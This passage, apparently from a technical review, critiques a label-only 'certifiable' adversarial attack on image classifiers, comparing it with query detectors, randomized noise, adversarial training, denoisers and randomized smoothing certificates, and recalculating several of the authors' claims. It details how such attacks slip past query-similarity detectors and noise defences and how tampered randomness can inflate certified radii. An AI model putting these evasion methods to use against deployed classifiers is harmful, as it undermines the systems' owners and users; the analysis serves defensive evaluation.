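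The pattern might appear when the attacker moves the centre, because each move can change the average score. Over several batches, the scores would then rise or fall in steps, which the Ljung-Box test might detect. But the feature-based attack on ImageNet needs only about three batches on average, so there would be few steps to detect. An experiment would be needed to show whether the second phase catches the attack.

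In the same test, Blacklight flagged 97 of 100 noisy sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 of 100 on ImageNet. These results depend on the amount of noise, which the paper doesn't state for this test, so they may not conflict with Blacklight's failure against the certifiable attack. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues describe similar sequences with a standard deviation of 0.1, without giving the unit. Hardly any hashes should have matched if this means a tenth of the full brightness range, but nearly all should have if it means a tenth of one brightness step (own calculations). The high detection rates fit the second reading much better.

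### Detectors that examine a single image

A defender can also check each image separately for signs of an attack. This doesn't require linking queries, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. Since the certifiable attack always adds noise, Hong and colleagues trained a network to tell noisy images from clean ones. At a noise scale of 0.5 it detected 99% of the noisy images, but at 0.025 it detected fewer than 1%.

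Such weak noise may still be detectable despite the low figure. Hong and colleagues don't say which noise scales they used for training or how often the detector flagged clean images. A network trained on heavy noise may treat weak noise as clean, and training it on noise of 0.025 could give a different result. Large photographs should be easier to check than CIFAR-10 images because they contain more smooth areas where noise stands out. However, a service that rejects noisy images would also reject ordinary photos taken in poor light.

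The result suggests that the version of the attack with a 90% threshold, which mostly uses noise of 0.25, could be detected. Hong and colleagues report no detection rate for that noise level, but it is closer to the level that their detector recognized almost perfectly. They suggest that the diffusion denoiser might hide the noise, but they didn't test the denoiser against the detector.

Hong and colleagues also tested their attack against feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and flags it as suspicious if the model's output changes a lot. Using CIFAR-10 images, a noise scale of 0.25 and a threshold of 90%, they compared their certifiable attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method that uses full knowledge of the model. The detector's ROC score was 0.26 for the certifiable attack and 0.38 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They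 conclude that their attack is harder to detect.

The scores don't support that conclusion. An ROC score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.26 means the attack images usually looked less suspicious than clean images, because simplifying them changed the model's output less. A defender could reverse the rule and flag images for which the output changes unusually little. The scores would then be 0.74 for the certifiable attack and 0.62 for the Carlini-Wagner attack (own calculation), so the certifiable attack would be easier to detect.

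Hong and colleagues explain the lower score by noting that images near a certified example also tend to fool the model, so a small modification seldom changes the answer. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the other attack's score is also worse than guessing. The scoring may have been reversed by mistake, or the detector may have been poorly suited to these images. Even with the rule reversed, a score of 0.74 is too low for a practical detector, because catching most attacks would mean refusing many ordinary images. The test also used only heavy noise, so it doesn't show how feature squeezing would perform at the scale of 0.025 that defeated Blacklight.

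## Why noise added by the defender does not stop the attack

A defender who can't recognize an attacker's queries can still make the answers less useful by adding noise to the model's inputs, internals or outputs. Such randomized defences badly disrupt many ordinary attacks but hardly affect the certifiable attack, mainly because it counts wrong answers over a whole batch of queries. Ordinary attacks can be modified to do something similar.

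### How noise spoils the search

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that query attacks assume the model's answer is for the exact image the attacker sent. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analyse a defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that breaks this assumption by adding new Gaussian noise to every query. An attacker who compares the answers for two nearly identical images is therefore also comparing two different noise patterns.

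Suppose a small step lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.81 to 0.80, but the defender's noise makes each reported probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two reports then has a standard deviation of 0.042, about four times the change the attacker wants to detect. In about 41% of comparisons, the probability will seem to rise and the attacker will reject a good step (own calculations).

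How much the noise slows an attack depends on its size relative to the attacker's trial steps. For attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the defender's noise scale and μ is the attacker's step size. Noise equal to the step size raises this bound about sixfold, and noise 20 times as large raises it about 860-fold (own calculations). The real slowdown can be smaller, since these are upper bounds.

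The attacker can respond with larger steps. When both the noise and the steps had a scale of 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But large steps give a poorer estimate of the direction. On ImageNet, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the NES failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The defender also can't keep raising the noise without losing accuracy. Noise of 0.02 lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 96.6% to 93.6%. Qin and colleagues raised it to 0.05 and kept 92.4% accuracy, but only after further training on noisy images.

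In the version of output noise that Hong and colleagues tested, the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. This rarely changes the label unless the two highest logits are close. If the true label leads by 0.28, the noise reverses the order 16% of the time, but if it leads by 1, this happens only about once in 5,000 queries (own calculations). Ordinary users therefore notice little, but the noise disrupts label-based attacks because they work close to the decision boundary, where the lead is small.

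A defender can also add noise to the network's hidden layers. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* that this improves resistance to both score-based and label-based attacks. Hong and colleagues didn't test this kind of defence.

### Why a randomized query still works

The binomial bound and the theorem about moving the distribution both hold when the model's answers are randomised, so the guarantee applies to the model and its defence together.

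For input noise the combined effect is easy to calculate, because the variances of independent Gaussian noise add up. The attacker's noise of 0.025 and the defender's noise of 0.02 combine to

√(0.025² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.032.

Apart from the effect of clipping, the defended model receives the same kind of images as an undefended model would if the attacker used noise of 0.032.

Whether the defender's noise helps the attacker depends on the threshold. If the decision boundary is flat, the extra noise spreads the noisy copies of a centre more evenly across it, which moves the success probability towards one half. For example, if 10% of the copies would fool the undefended model, the defender's noise raises the share to 16%, and if 90% would fool it, the noise lowers the share to 84% (own calculations).

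Hong and colleagues tested the noise defences only at a threshold of 10%, where the extra noise should favour the attacker. They report that input noise reduced their attack's average distance from the original by 4.2% and its queries by 2.1%, which they attribute to the larger total variance. But the feature-based version on ImageNet needed slightly more queries (154 instead of 148) and ended slightly further from the original. At a threshold of 90%, the same noise would probably hinder the attack slightly.

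### Results against input and output noise

The table gives the average success rates that Hong and colleagues report. The arrows show the change when the defender adds noise.

| Attacks and defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other attacks, input noise | 92% → 30% | 95% → 29% | 69% → 25% |
| Label-based attacks, output noise | 84% → 41% | 89% → 45% | 60% → 24% |
| Score-based attacks, output noise | 100% → 91% | 100% → 95% | 72% → 62% |
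| Certifiable attack, under either defence | 93% | 99% | 99% |

The label-based averages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are slightly inconsistent because two attacks, PointWise and SparseEvo, are included in the figures with noise but not in those without. With both attacks included throughout, average success falls from 86% to 41% on CIFAR-10 and from 66% to 24% on ImageNet (own calculations), so the conclusion is the same.

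The attacks also differ widely, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the ImageNet model's accuracy under selected attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was 67% to 68%. The figures without noise come from the Blacklight test, in which the model kept answering queries.

| Attack | No noise | Input noise | Output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, ℓ∞ version (scores) | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
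| Square Attack, ℓ∞ version (scores) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| NES, ℓ∞ version (scores) | 7.0% | 49.8% | 18.6% |
| GeoDA, ℓ2 version (labels) | 3.9% | 47.4% | 40.6% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, ℓ2 version (labels) | 11.4% | 55.7% | 49.5% |
| PointWise (labels) | 0.0% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| Certifiable attack, feature-based start (labels) | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Certifiable attack, binary search (labels) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

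Input noise did little to stop the two strongest score-based attacks. The ℓ∞ version of the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 10.4% after an average of 27 queries, and the ℓ2 version reduced it to 13.6% after 18. Bandit reduced it to 6.7% after 10. Both attacks change the image a lot within a few queries, so they make few close comparisons that noise could disrupt. The feature-based certifiable attack used 154 queries but ended much closer to the original image, at a distance of 14.0 compared with about 25. Its advantage is clearest over the other label-based attacks, all of which left at least 38% accuracy under either kind of noise.

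Noise can make an attack that relies on single answers from the model almost ineffective, as it did with PointWise. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 90.5%, PointWise reduced accuracy to zero without noise, but only to 89.8% under output noise. An attack that moves closer to the original input after every wrong label also does so when the noise caused the wrong label, so it can end deep inside the region where the model is nearly always right.

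### Certification or averaging?

Attackers usually counter a random defence by sending each query several times and averaging the answers, a method called expectation over transformation. In the tiger cat example, averaging ten reports for each image cuts the share of misleading comparisons from 41% to 23%, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 1% (own calculations). A randomized query also combines many answers, 50 in these experiments. Hong and colleagues report no test in which the other attacks averaged repeated queries, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from certification and how much from averaging.

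*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) used the Square Attack to compare several current defences, including its own, which multiplies all the logits by the same random factor. The table gives the attack's success rates from this study and the one by Qin and colleagues.

| Defence | Study | Single answers | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.02, CIFAR-10 | Qin and colleagues | 70% | 84% | 88% |
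| Input noise of 0.02, ImageNet | Qin and colleagues | 65% | 80% | 83% |
| Input noise of 0.02, CIFAR-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| Output noise, CIFAR-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Hidden-layer noise, CIFAR-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Random scaling by 0.5 to 10, CIFAR-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 40% | 51% | 55% |

Qin and colleagues kept the limit at 10,000 queries, so averaging left fewer steps, but the attack still did better. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps regardless of how many answers each step used, so part of their improvement comes from a larger query budget. Averaging doesn't help every attack. With a fixed budget on ImageNet, the NES attack's failure rate rose from 76% to 78% when it averaged ten answers.

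Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect on their defence, but ten answers are few to average when the noise is several times larger than the change the attacker is looking for. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a random defence needs enough samples to approximate the model's expected output, and puts the usual number at 10 to 30.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) had already designed a label-based attack for noisy models in *PopSkipJump*. It modifies HopSkipJumpAttack to send more queries when the answers are noisier, and they found that existing randomized defences gave almost no extra protection against it. The attack certifies nothing, so an attacker who sees only labels doesn't need a certificate to overcome noise. Hong and colleagues didn't include it in their tests, though it would be the most relevant comparison.

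The attack withstands the defender's noise because it uses 50 answers to judge each centre and looks for a centre that still works when its copies are noisy. The certificate plays only a small part in the search. Its statistical bound explains why requiring at least 14 wrong answers out of 50 is sensible, but at these settings an attacker with no knowledge of the theory could apply the same cut-off, and the binary search would proceed identically.

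The attacker's own noise has one clear advantage over plain averaging. When the defender adds input noise, sending the same image 50 times amounts to a randomized query that uses the defender's noise. Blacklight would detect the identical images at once, whereas it misses the certifiable attack's noisy copies. The certifiable attack should therefore do well against a service that combines a query-similarity detector with random noise, but Hong and colleagues tested the two defences separately.

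### Randomness and the persistent attacker

Random answers also give an attacker more chances, because resubmitting the same image can produce a different answer, which cannot happen with a deterministic model. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated draws from an adversarial distribution. A model that labels an image correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 tries (own calculation).

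PointWise keeps only images that have fooled the model at least once, so its poor results suggest that Hong and colleagues checked its finished images with a new query. If each finished image got only one check, the comparison was uneven, because the certifiable attack could keep drawing samples until one worked. An image that fools the noisy model 20% of the time will usually fail a single check, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions (own calculation).

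Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness made several published defences robust. They made a deterministic version of each defence by fixing its random noise, and attacked both versions with full access to the model. One defence adds noise to the input and then cleans it with a diffusion model. The random version classified 88% of attacked images correctly, compared with 67% for a version with one fixed noise pattern and 83% for one that alternated between two. The difference disappeared with three patterns, so most of the protection came from the cleaning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness added without a principled reason.

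The input-noise defence has no cleaning step. If the defender used the same noise pattern for every image, an ordinary attack could treat the defended model as a deterministic one. The defender could also compute the noise from the image, so that identical images get the same noise but a slightly different image gets new noise. This would stop an attacker from averaging over identical queries, but it wouldn't affect a randomized query, because its images all differ.

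Newer defences of this type mostly target score-based attacks. Random logit scaling never changes the top label, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore ineffective against label-based attacks. Against this defence, the certifiable attack would receive the same answers as from an undefended model. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also present defences against score-based attacks.

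### When averaging misleads

A randomized ensemble defends against attacks by keeping several classifiers and picking one at random for each query. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the standard test can make this defence look stronger than it is. The test follows the gradient of the loss (a measure of error) averaged over all the classifiers, and the resulting direction may not fool any of them.

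Suppose an ensemble has two classifiers whose flat boundaries are at right angles, each 1 away from the image, and the attacker may move the image by 1.2. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble half the time. Moving in the average direction, halfway between the two, brings the image only 0.85 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither classifier (own calculation).

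Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack on randomized ensembles that goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's average accuracy. Under the standard test, an ensemble of two classifiers had seemed about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained model, but under the new attack it was less robust. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out when randomized ensembles can help and proposes a better way to train them.

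A randomized query avoids this mistake because it averages right and wrong answers instead of losses. In the example, a centre well beyond one boundary would have a measured success rate of about 50%, which is correct. That is well above a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 90% would require a centre that fools both classifiers. The attacker would still have to find such a centre, and the measurement doesn't show where to look.

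### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model so that errors are further from ordinary images, and it contains no randomness to average out. Hong and colleagues tested their attack on two CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, a well-known version of the method. The network trained against ℓ∞ changes had a clean accuracy of 80.9%, and the one trained against ℓ2 changes had 59.2%.

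| Attack | Accuracy left, ℓ∞ training | Queries | Distance | Accuracy left, ℓ2 training | Queries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 5.7% | 854 | 4.4 | 4.6% | 991 | 3.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 36.5% | 2,149 | 1.9 | 5.1% | 1,332 | 3.5 |
| PointWise | 9.3% | 3,460 | 4.4 | 0.6% | 4,845 | 5.4 |
| Certifiable attack, feature-based start | 21.2% | 548 | 4.3 | 20.4% | 809 | 6.1 |
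| Certifiable attack, binary search | 9.8% | 412 | 6.3 | 0.0% | 461 | 8.2 |

The certifiable attack loses most of its advantage against adversarially trained networks. The feature-based version left 20% to 21% accuracy on both networks, more than many of the other attacks did. One likely reason is that its starting point comes from an ordinary network, and changes that confuse such a network may transfer poorly to an adversarially trained one. On the ℓ∞ network, the label-based attack RayS left only 7.3% accuracy at the same distance, using 721 queries instead of 548.

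The binary search reduced accuracy to zero only on the ℓ2 network, and it needed a distance of 8.2. That is well above the ℓ2 limit of 5 that applied to most of the rival attacks in that test, and equals about 38 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the image (own calculation). Hong and colleagues say that their attack needs far fewer queries than the others, which is true of most of them. On the ℓ∞ network, however, the score-based attack SignHunter used 439 queries, about as many as the binary search, and left only 4.4% accuracy at a distance of 4.4.

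A defender can also combine adversarial training with noise. When Qin and colleagues added noise of 0.05 to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack's failure rate rose from 50% to 73%, even though they had tuned the attack's step size and amount of averaging in the attacker's favour. Clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. Hong and colleagues didn't test this combination, which would be harder for their attack than noise alone because adversarial training removes many of the nearby errors.

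### A denoiser trained on the attacker's noise

In the last of these defences, the defender knows what kind of noise the attacker uses and removes it before classification. Hong and colleagues trained a denoising network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of 0.25. They trained it both to restore the clean image and to make the classifier's output match the output for the clean image. They then attacked the combined system with a threshold of 90%.

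The paper's results table lists three noise scales as settings of the defence, but in the text it is the attacker's noise that varies. The measured distances fit the text better. In the last row, for example, samples with noise of 0.25 would be about 16 from the original (own calculation), but the reported distance is 20.5. The table below therefore treats the scales as the attacker's and sets the results beside those for the undefended model.

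| Attacker's noise scale | Mean distance | Randomized queries | Certified attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.0 → 7.7 | 18.3 → 34.1 | 94.2% → 87.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 → 10.2 | 14.4 → 29.8 | 91.2% → 88.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4 → 8.1 | 11.4 → 26.5 | 90.0% → 86.6% |

The denoiser made the attack much more conspicuous and roughly doubled the number of randomized queries, to about 30,000 model queries per image at a batch size of 1,000. The centre also had to move by the equivalent of 36 to 47 brightness steps per value (own calculations). This change stands out most at a noise scale of 0.50, where the centre had barely needed to move without the denoiser. That is further evidence that heavy noise alone had caused most of the errors on the undefended model.

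The certified attack rate fell by only three to seven percentage points. The attacker measures the denoiser and the classifier as a single system, and keeps searching until that system makes enough mistakes. A denoiser trained on random noise learns to remove changes that differ from copy to copy, but the displacement of the centre is the same in every copy and can remain after denoising. Hong and colleagues don't report the denoised system's accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown how much accuracy ordinary users would lose.

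They also didn't test the denoiser against the version of the attack with a noise scale of 0.025, where it would probably have less effect. In the binary-search attack on the VGG network, for example, most of the change came from the displacement of the centre, and that displacement would remain even if the denoiser removed all the noise.

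## What a certified attack shows about a certified defence

Defenders who use randomized smoothing usually train the base classifier on noisy images, so that it still recognizes them after the smoothed classifier adds noise. Hong and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. They conclude that smoothing with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of at most 12.8%. The measurements are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them at any radius such a defence could certify.

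### The 12.8% claim

The networks were trained with noise of 0.12, 0.25 or 0.50. The attack always used noise of 0.25, a threshold of 90% and batches of 1,000. The table gives the results Hong and colleagues report, with an ordinary network in the first row.

| Training noise | Sample distance | Mean distance | Randomized queries | Certified attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.95 | 2.34 | 14.35 | 91.21% |
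| 0.12 | 13.93 | 6.72 | 23.93 | 88.40% |
| 0.25 | 16.07 | 11.84 | 33.93 | 87.20% |
| 0.50 | 15.84 | 10.12 | 29.57 | 90.60% |

Noise training made the attack much harder. At a training noise of 0.25, the centre had to move five times as far as on the ordinary network, and the search took about 34,000 model queries per image (own calculation). The sample distance rose far less because noise accounts for much of it in every row. Heavy noise alone no longer causes errors in a network trained with it, so the attacker has to change the picture itself.

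The network trained on noise of 0.50 was easier to attack than the one trained on 0.25, perhaps because it was less accurate. In the 2019 tests by Cohen and colleagues, raising the noise from 0.25 to 0.50 cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 66%, so it misclassified more images before any attack.

Hong and colleagues get 12.8% by subtracting the attack rate of 87.2% from 100%. They say they computed no smoothing certificates. The paper calls the attack rate "certified accuracy", a term defenders use for something else, and this may have encouraged the subtraction by making the two numbers look like parts of the same total.

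### Certified accuracy at a radius

For a defence, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, so any figure for it must state r. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest radius they could certify with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, even if the network gave the same label for every sample (own calculations).

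| Noise (σ) | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 3.8 |

Later training methods improved on these early results, but at σ = 0.25 the certified accuracy was already 61%, 42% and 25% at the three radii from 0.25 to 0.75, all well above 12.8%. The base classifier was a 110-layer residual network, the design Hong and colleagues used for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments at this noise scale.

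The two sets of results don't conflict, because they concern different distances. The attack's centres were 11.84 from the clean images on average, about twelve times the largest radius the defence could certify. To certify a radius of 11.84 at σ = 0.25, a defender would need about 10⁴⁹⁰ noisy copies of the image (own calculation). Certified accuracy at that distance is zero whether or not anyone attacks the model, so a defender learns nothing from a limit of 12.8% there.

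The subtraction would also give a perfect classifier a certified accuracy of zero. The definition of a certifiable attack sets no limit on distance, so an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a bus. The classifier would correctly label it "bus", but this would count as an error. A displacement of 11.84 is already more than half the typical distance between two unrelated CIFAR-10 images, and if spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about 54 brightness steps (own calculations).

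### When both certificates can hold

An attack certificate does limit a smoothing certificate if both concern the same base classifier and the same noise. Let s be the distance between the clean image x and the attacker's centre x'. The defender has shown that the base classifier labels at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x correctly. By the smoothing bound, it must then label at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) of the noisy copies of x' correctly. The attacker has shown that it labels at most 1 − p of them correctly. Both statements can be true only if

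Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) ≤ 1 − p.

Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), this rearranges to

s ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) + Φ⁻¹(p)] = R + σΦ⁻¹(p),

where R is the certified radius (own derivation). If two certificates broke this rule, at least one would have to be wrong, either through an unlucky sample or because the model or the noise wasn't what its owner assumed.

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. An attack with a threshold of 90% must keep its centre at least 0.90 from the clean image. With a threshold of 50%, the minimum distance is exactly the certified radius. With a threshold of 10%, Φ⁻¹(p) is negative, so the centre can be as close as 0.26 (own calculations). The attacker's certificate is then valid even though the centre is well inside the defender's radius.

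Both the defence's guarantee and the attacker's can hold, because the smoothed classifier needs the base classifier to be right on only a majority of noisy copies. At a distance of 0.26, the base classifier still labels at least 90% of them correctly, so the smoothed classifier gives the right label even though one copy in ten may fool the base classifier. A copy that fools the base classifier may not fool the smoothed one, which adds its own noise and takes another vote.

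Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to move the centre of the noise away from the clean image. In the 2019 results for σ = 0.25, 16% of the CIFAR-10 test images had a correct label and a certified radius below 0.25, so the base classifier must have mislabelled roughly 16% or more of their noisy copies. The smoothed classifier failed to label another 23% of the images correctly, and for those the base classifier mislabelled about half or more of the noisy copies. For these 39% of test images, an attacker with the same noise and a large enough batch could certify a success probability of at least 10% with the noise centred on the clean image (own calculations).

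The inequality also gives a way to derive a proper upper limit on certified accuracy from an attack. With a threshold of 90% and σ = 0.25, an image whose certified centre is at distance s can't have a certified radius above s − 0.32. To bound certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, one would count the images with centres closer than 0.82 and subtract their share from 100% (own calculation). The attack would have to treat out-of-range pixel values the same way as the defence. Hong and colleagues report only the average distance, so the published figures aren't enough for this count. If the defender smooths each network with the noise it was trained on, the method would also work only for the network trained on 0.25, because the attack's noise doesn't match the other two.

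When a certificate and an attack use different noise scales, the certificate sets no minimum distance for an attack on the base classifier. The main comparisons with other attacks used σ = 0.025, so the noisy copies were only a tenth as far from their centre as those used for a certificate at σ = 0.25. A network could mislabel all the closer copies and still label 99% of the farther ones correctly.

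### Certificates for wrong answers

Other researchers have found weaknesses in how people use certificates. The most basic is that a certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change for nearby inputs, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. *Position* gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which can certify every image even though most of its answers are wrong. If someone has already attacked an image, the radius computed for it may be the distance back to the correct label.

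Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed images that exploit this. Their Shadow Attack uses full knowledge of the network to look for a change that is large in ℓ2 distance but hard to notice. It penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in the average colour and changes to the colour balance, so the change looks more like different lighting than static. It also tries to make the network give the same wrong label to 400 noisy copies of the altered image, which produces a large certified radius.

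The attack found a misclassified version of every image on which the smoothed classifier hadn't abstained. A stricter version of the attack, which had to change all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Images | Noise (σ) | Radius for natural images | Radius for attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
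| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a system that trusted images more when their radii were large would have favoured the attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues say that their attack images generally get larger radii than natural ones, but this wasn't true on ImageNet at the two higher noise scales. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels there, which may have kept the radii down.

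This attack shows that a certificate is not a reliable sign of a correct label. The theorem and its assumptions held, and the implementation was correct. The altered images were outside the certified radii of the originals, and Ghiasi and colleagues state that the false certificates are technically correct.

A certifiable attack can produce the same kind of false certificate using only hard labels. If at least 90% of the noisy copies of a centre get the same wrong label at σ = 0.25, smoothing would certify that label with a radius of 0.32 (own calculation), slightly more than the average radius for natural images. The untargeted attack doesn't guarantee this, because the wrong labels may differ. Hong and colleagues also don't try to make the displacement smooth, so a change as large as 11.84 is probably easy to see.

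### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also learn from a certificate where adversarial examples can't be. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this to speed up an attack on smoothed classifiers. While the label is right, the attack takes steps longer than the certified radius, because a shorter step can't change the label. Once the label is wrong, every image within the certified radius is also misclassified, so the attack can move almost that far back towards the original without checking. This is the rule Hong and colleagues use to move their distribution, but with the threshold set at 50%.

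Cullen and colleagues gave their attacker the noise scale and the ability to compute gradients through the smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median distance of 0.83. The median was 0.92 for projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack, and 3.13 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet at the same noise scale, the new attack had a median of 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent. However, it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent. Because the medians cover only successes, some of the new attack's advantage may come from excluding the harder images.

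The theorem held here too, with the CIFAR-10 attacks typically ending 56% beyond the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues say that their method doesn't compromise any individual certificate. Their description of the security as "illusory" when an attacker knows the certificate is too strong, because the guarantee inside the radius still holds. Knowing the certificate helps the attacker search more efficiently outside that radius.

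The distances also show that the 87.2% result gives little information about where a smoothed classifier fails. The median of 0.83 is about a fourteenth of the average displacement of 11.84 (own calculation). The comparison is rough, because the networks and noise scales differ and Hong and colleagues' attacker saw only labels. But an attack designed to find the nearest failure is a better way to measure how close that failure is.

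To make this kind of attack harder, Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted label. Hiding only the radius doesn't help, since anyone who knows the noise scale and how often each label came up can recalculate it. Their advice depends on keeping the base classifier private, because attackers who can query it directly can get the label counts from a randomized query.

### When a stated radius is wrong

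Rounding errors can break a certificate's guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the certified radius. The theorems behind certificates use real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents a search for adversarial examples that exploits the resulting errors. The search found some within the certified radii of linear classifiers, for which the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula, and of a neural network checked with a prominent verification program.

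Some of those successes might only reflect an error in measuring the size of the change, so the paper also tested a stricter condition, in which the exact size had to be inside the radius. Success rates fell but didn't reach zero. The failure was in the implementation, not in the theorem or its assumptions. The paper proposes fixing it with interval arithmetic that rounds outwards, so that the computed range always contains the true value.

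A smoothing certificate can also fail if the noise isn't what the theorem assumes. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker who can replace the noise distribution by tampering with the defender's random number generator. The altered generator still passes NIST's randomness tests at their default settings.

An attacker who secretly reduces the noise can make the defender certify too large a radius. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and 0.40 from the image. With the intended noise of 0.25, the base classifier labels 94.5% of the noisy copies correctly, which gives the correct radius of 0.40. If the attacker halves the noise, 99.93% of the copies are labelled correctly. The defender still puts 0.25 into the formula and gets a radius of 0.80, twice the real distance (own calculations). The theorem is still valid, but its assumption about the noise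 is false. This attack requires access to the defender's system, so it assumes a much more powerful attacker than one who can only send queries.

A certifiable attack is less exposed to both problems, because the attacker generates the noise and measures the real system, including its rounding errors. Only the theorem for moving the distribution relies on exact mathematics, and the attacker can remove that dependence by testing a new batch of samples at the final centre.

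### Regions where every point is adversarial

Hong and colleagues raised the certified attack rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet from 92.5% to 100% when they had access to the target network's weights. The certificate still guaranteed a minimum success rate for random samples.

An attacker who has the network's weights can also prove that every image in a region fools the network. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) does this by applying network verification tools to wrong labels. The method first collects misclassified images from an ordinary attack and fits a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel value. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the chosen wrong label everywhere in the box. If the proof fails, the method shrinks the box as little as it can and tries again.

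The largest network tested had six layers and about 62,000 neurons. On CIFAR-10 images, the method verified all 36 regions it started from, and the median region contained about 10⁵⁷³ images. This corresponds to only about 1.5 possible brightness levels for each of the 3,072 values in an image (own calculation). The initial attacks had changed each value by no more than about two brightness steps, so the regions were very close to the original pictures.

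This proof has no sampling error and guarantees that no sample can fail, whereas a 90% certificate allows one in ten to fail. But it requires access to the network's weights, and the network must be small enough for the verifier. Dimitrov and colleagues say their method can't yet handle datasets such as ImageNet. The certifiable attack works on ImageNet and needs only the model's predicted labels.

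They also show that an attack can have a high average success rate across a region but usually fail in one part of it. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared images in which at least 90% of random samples fooled the network. In each region, they then tested the corner closest to the original image, a tenth as wide as the region in every dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the images fooled the network, and in nine of those 14, none did. Each corner made up only a thousandth of its region (own calculation), so it barely affected the average.

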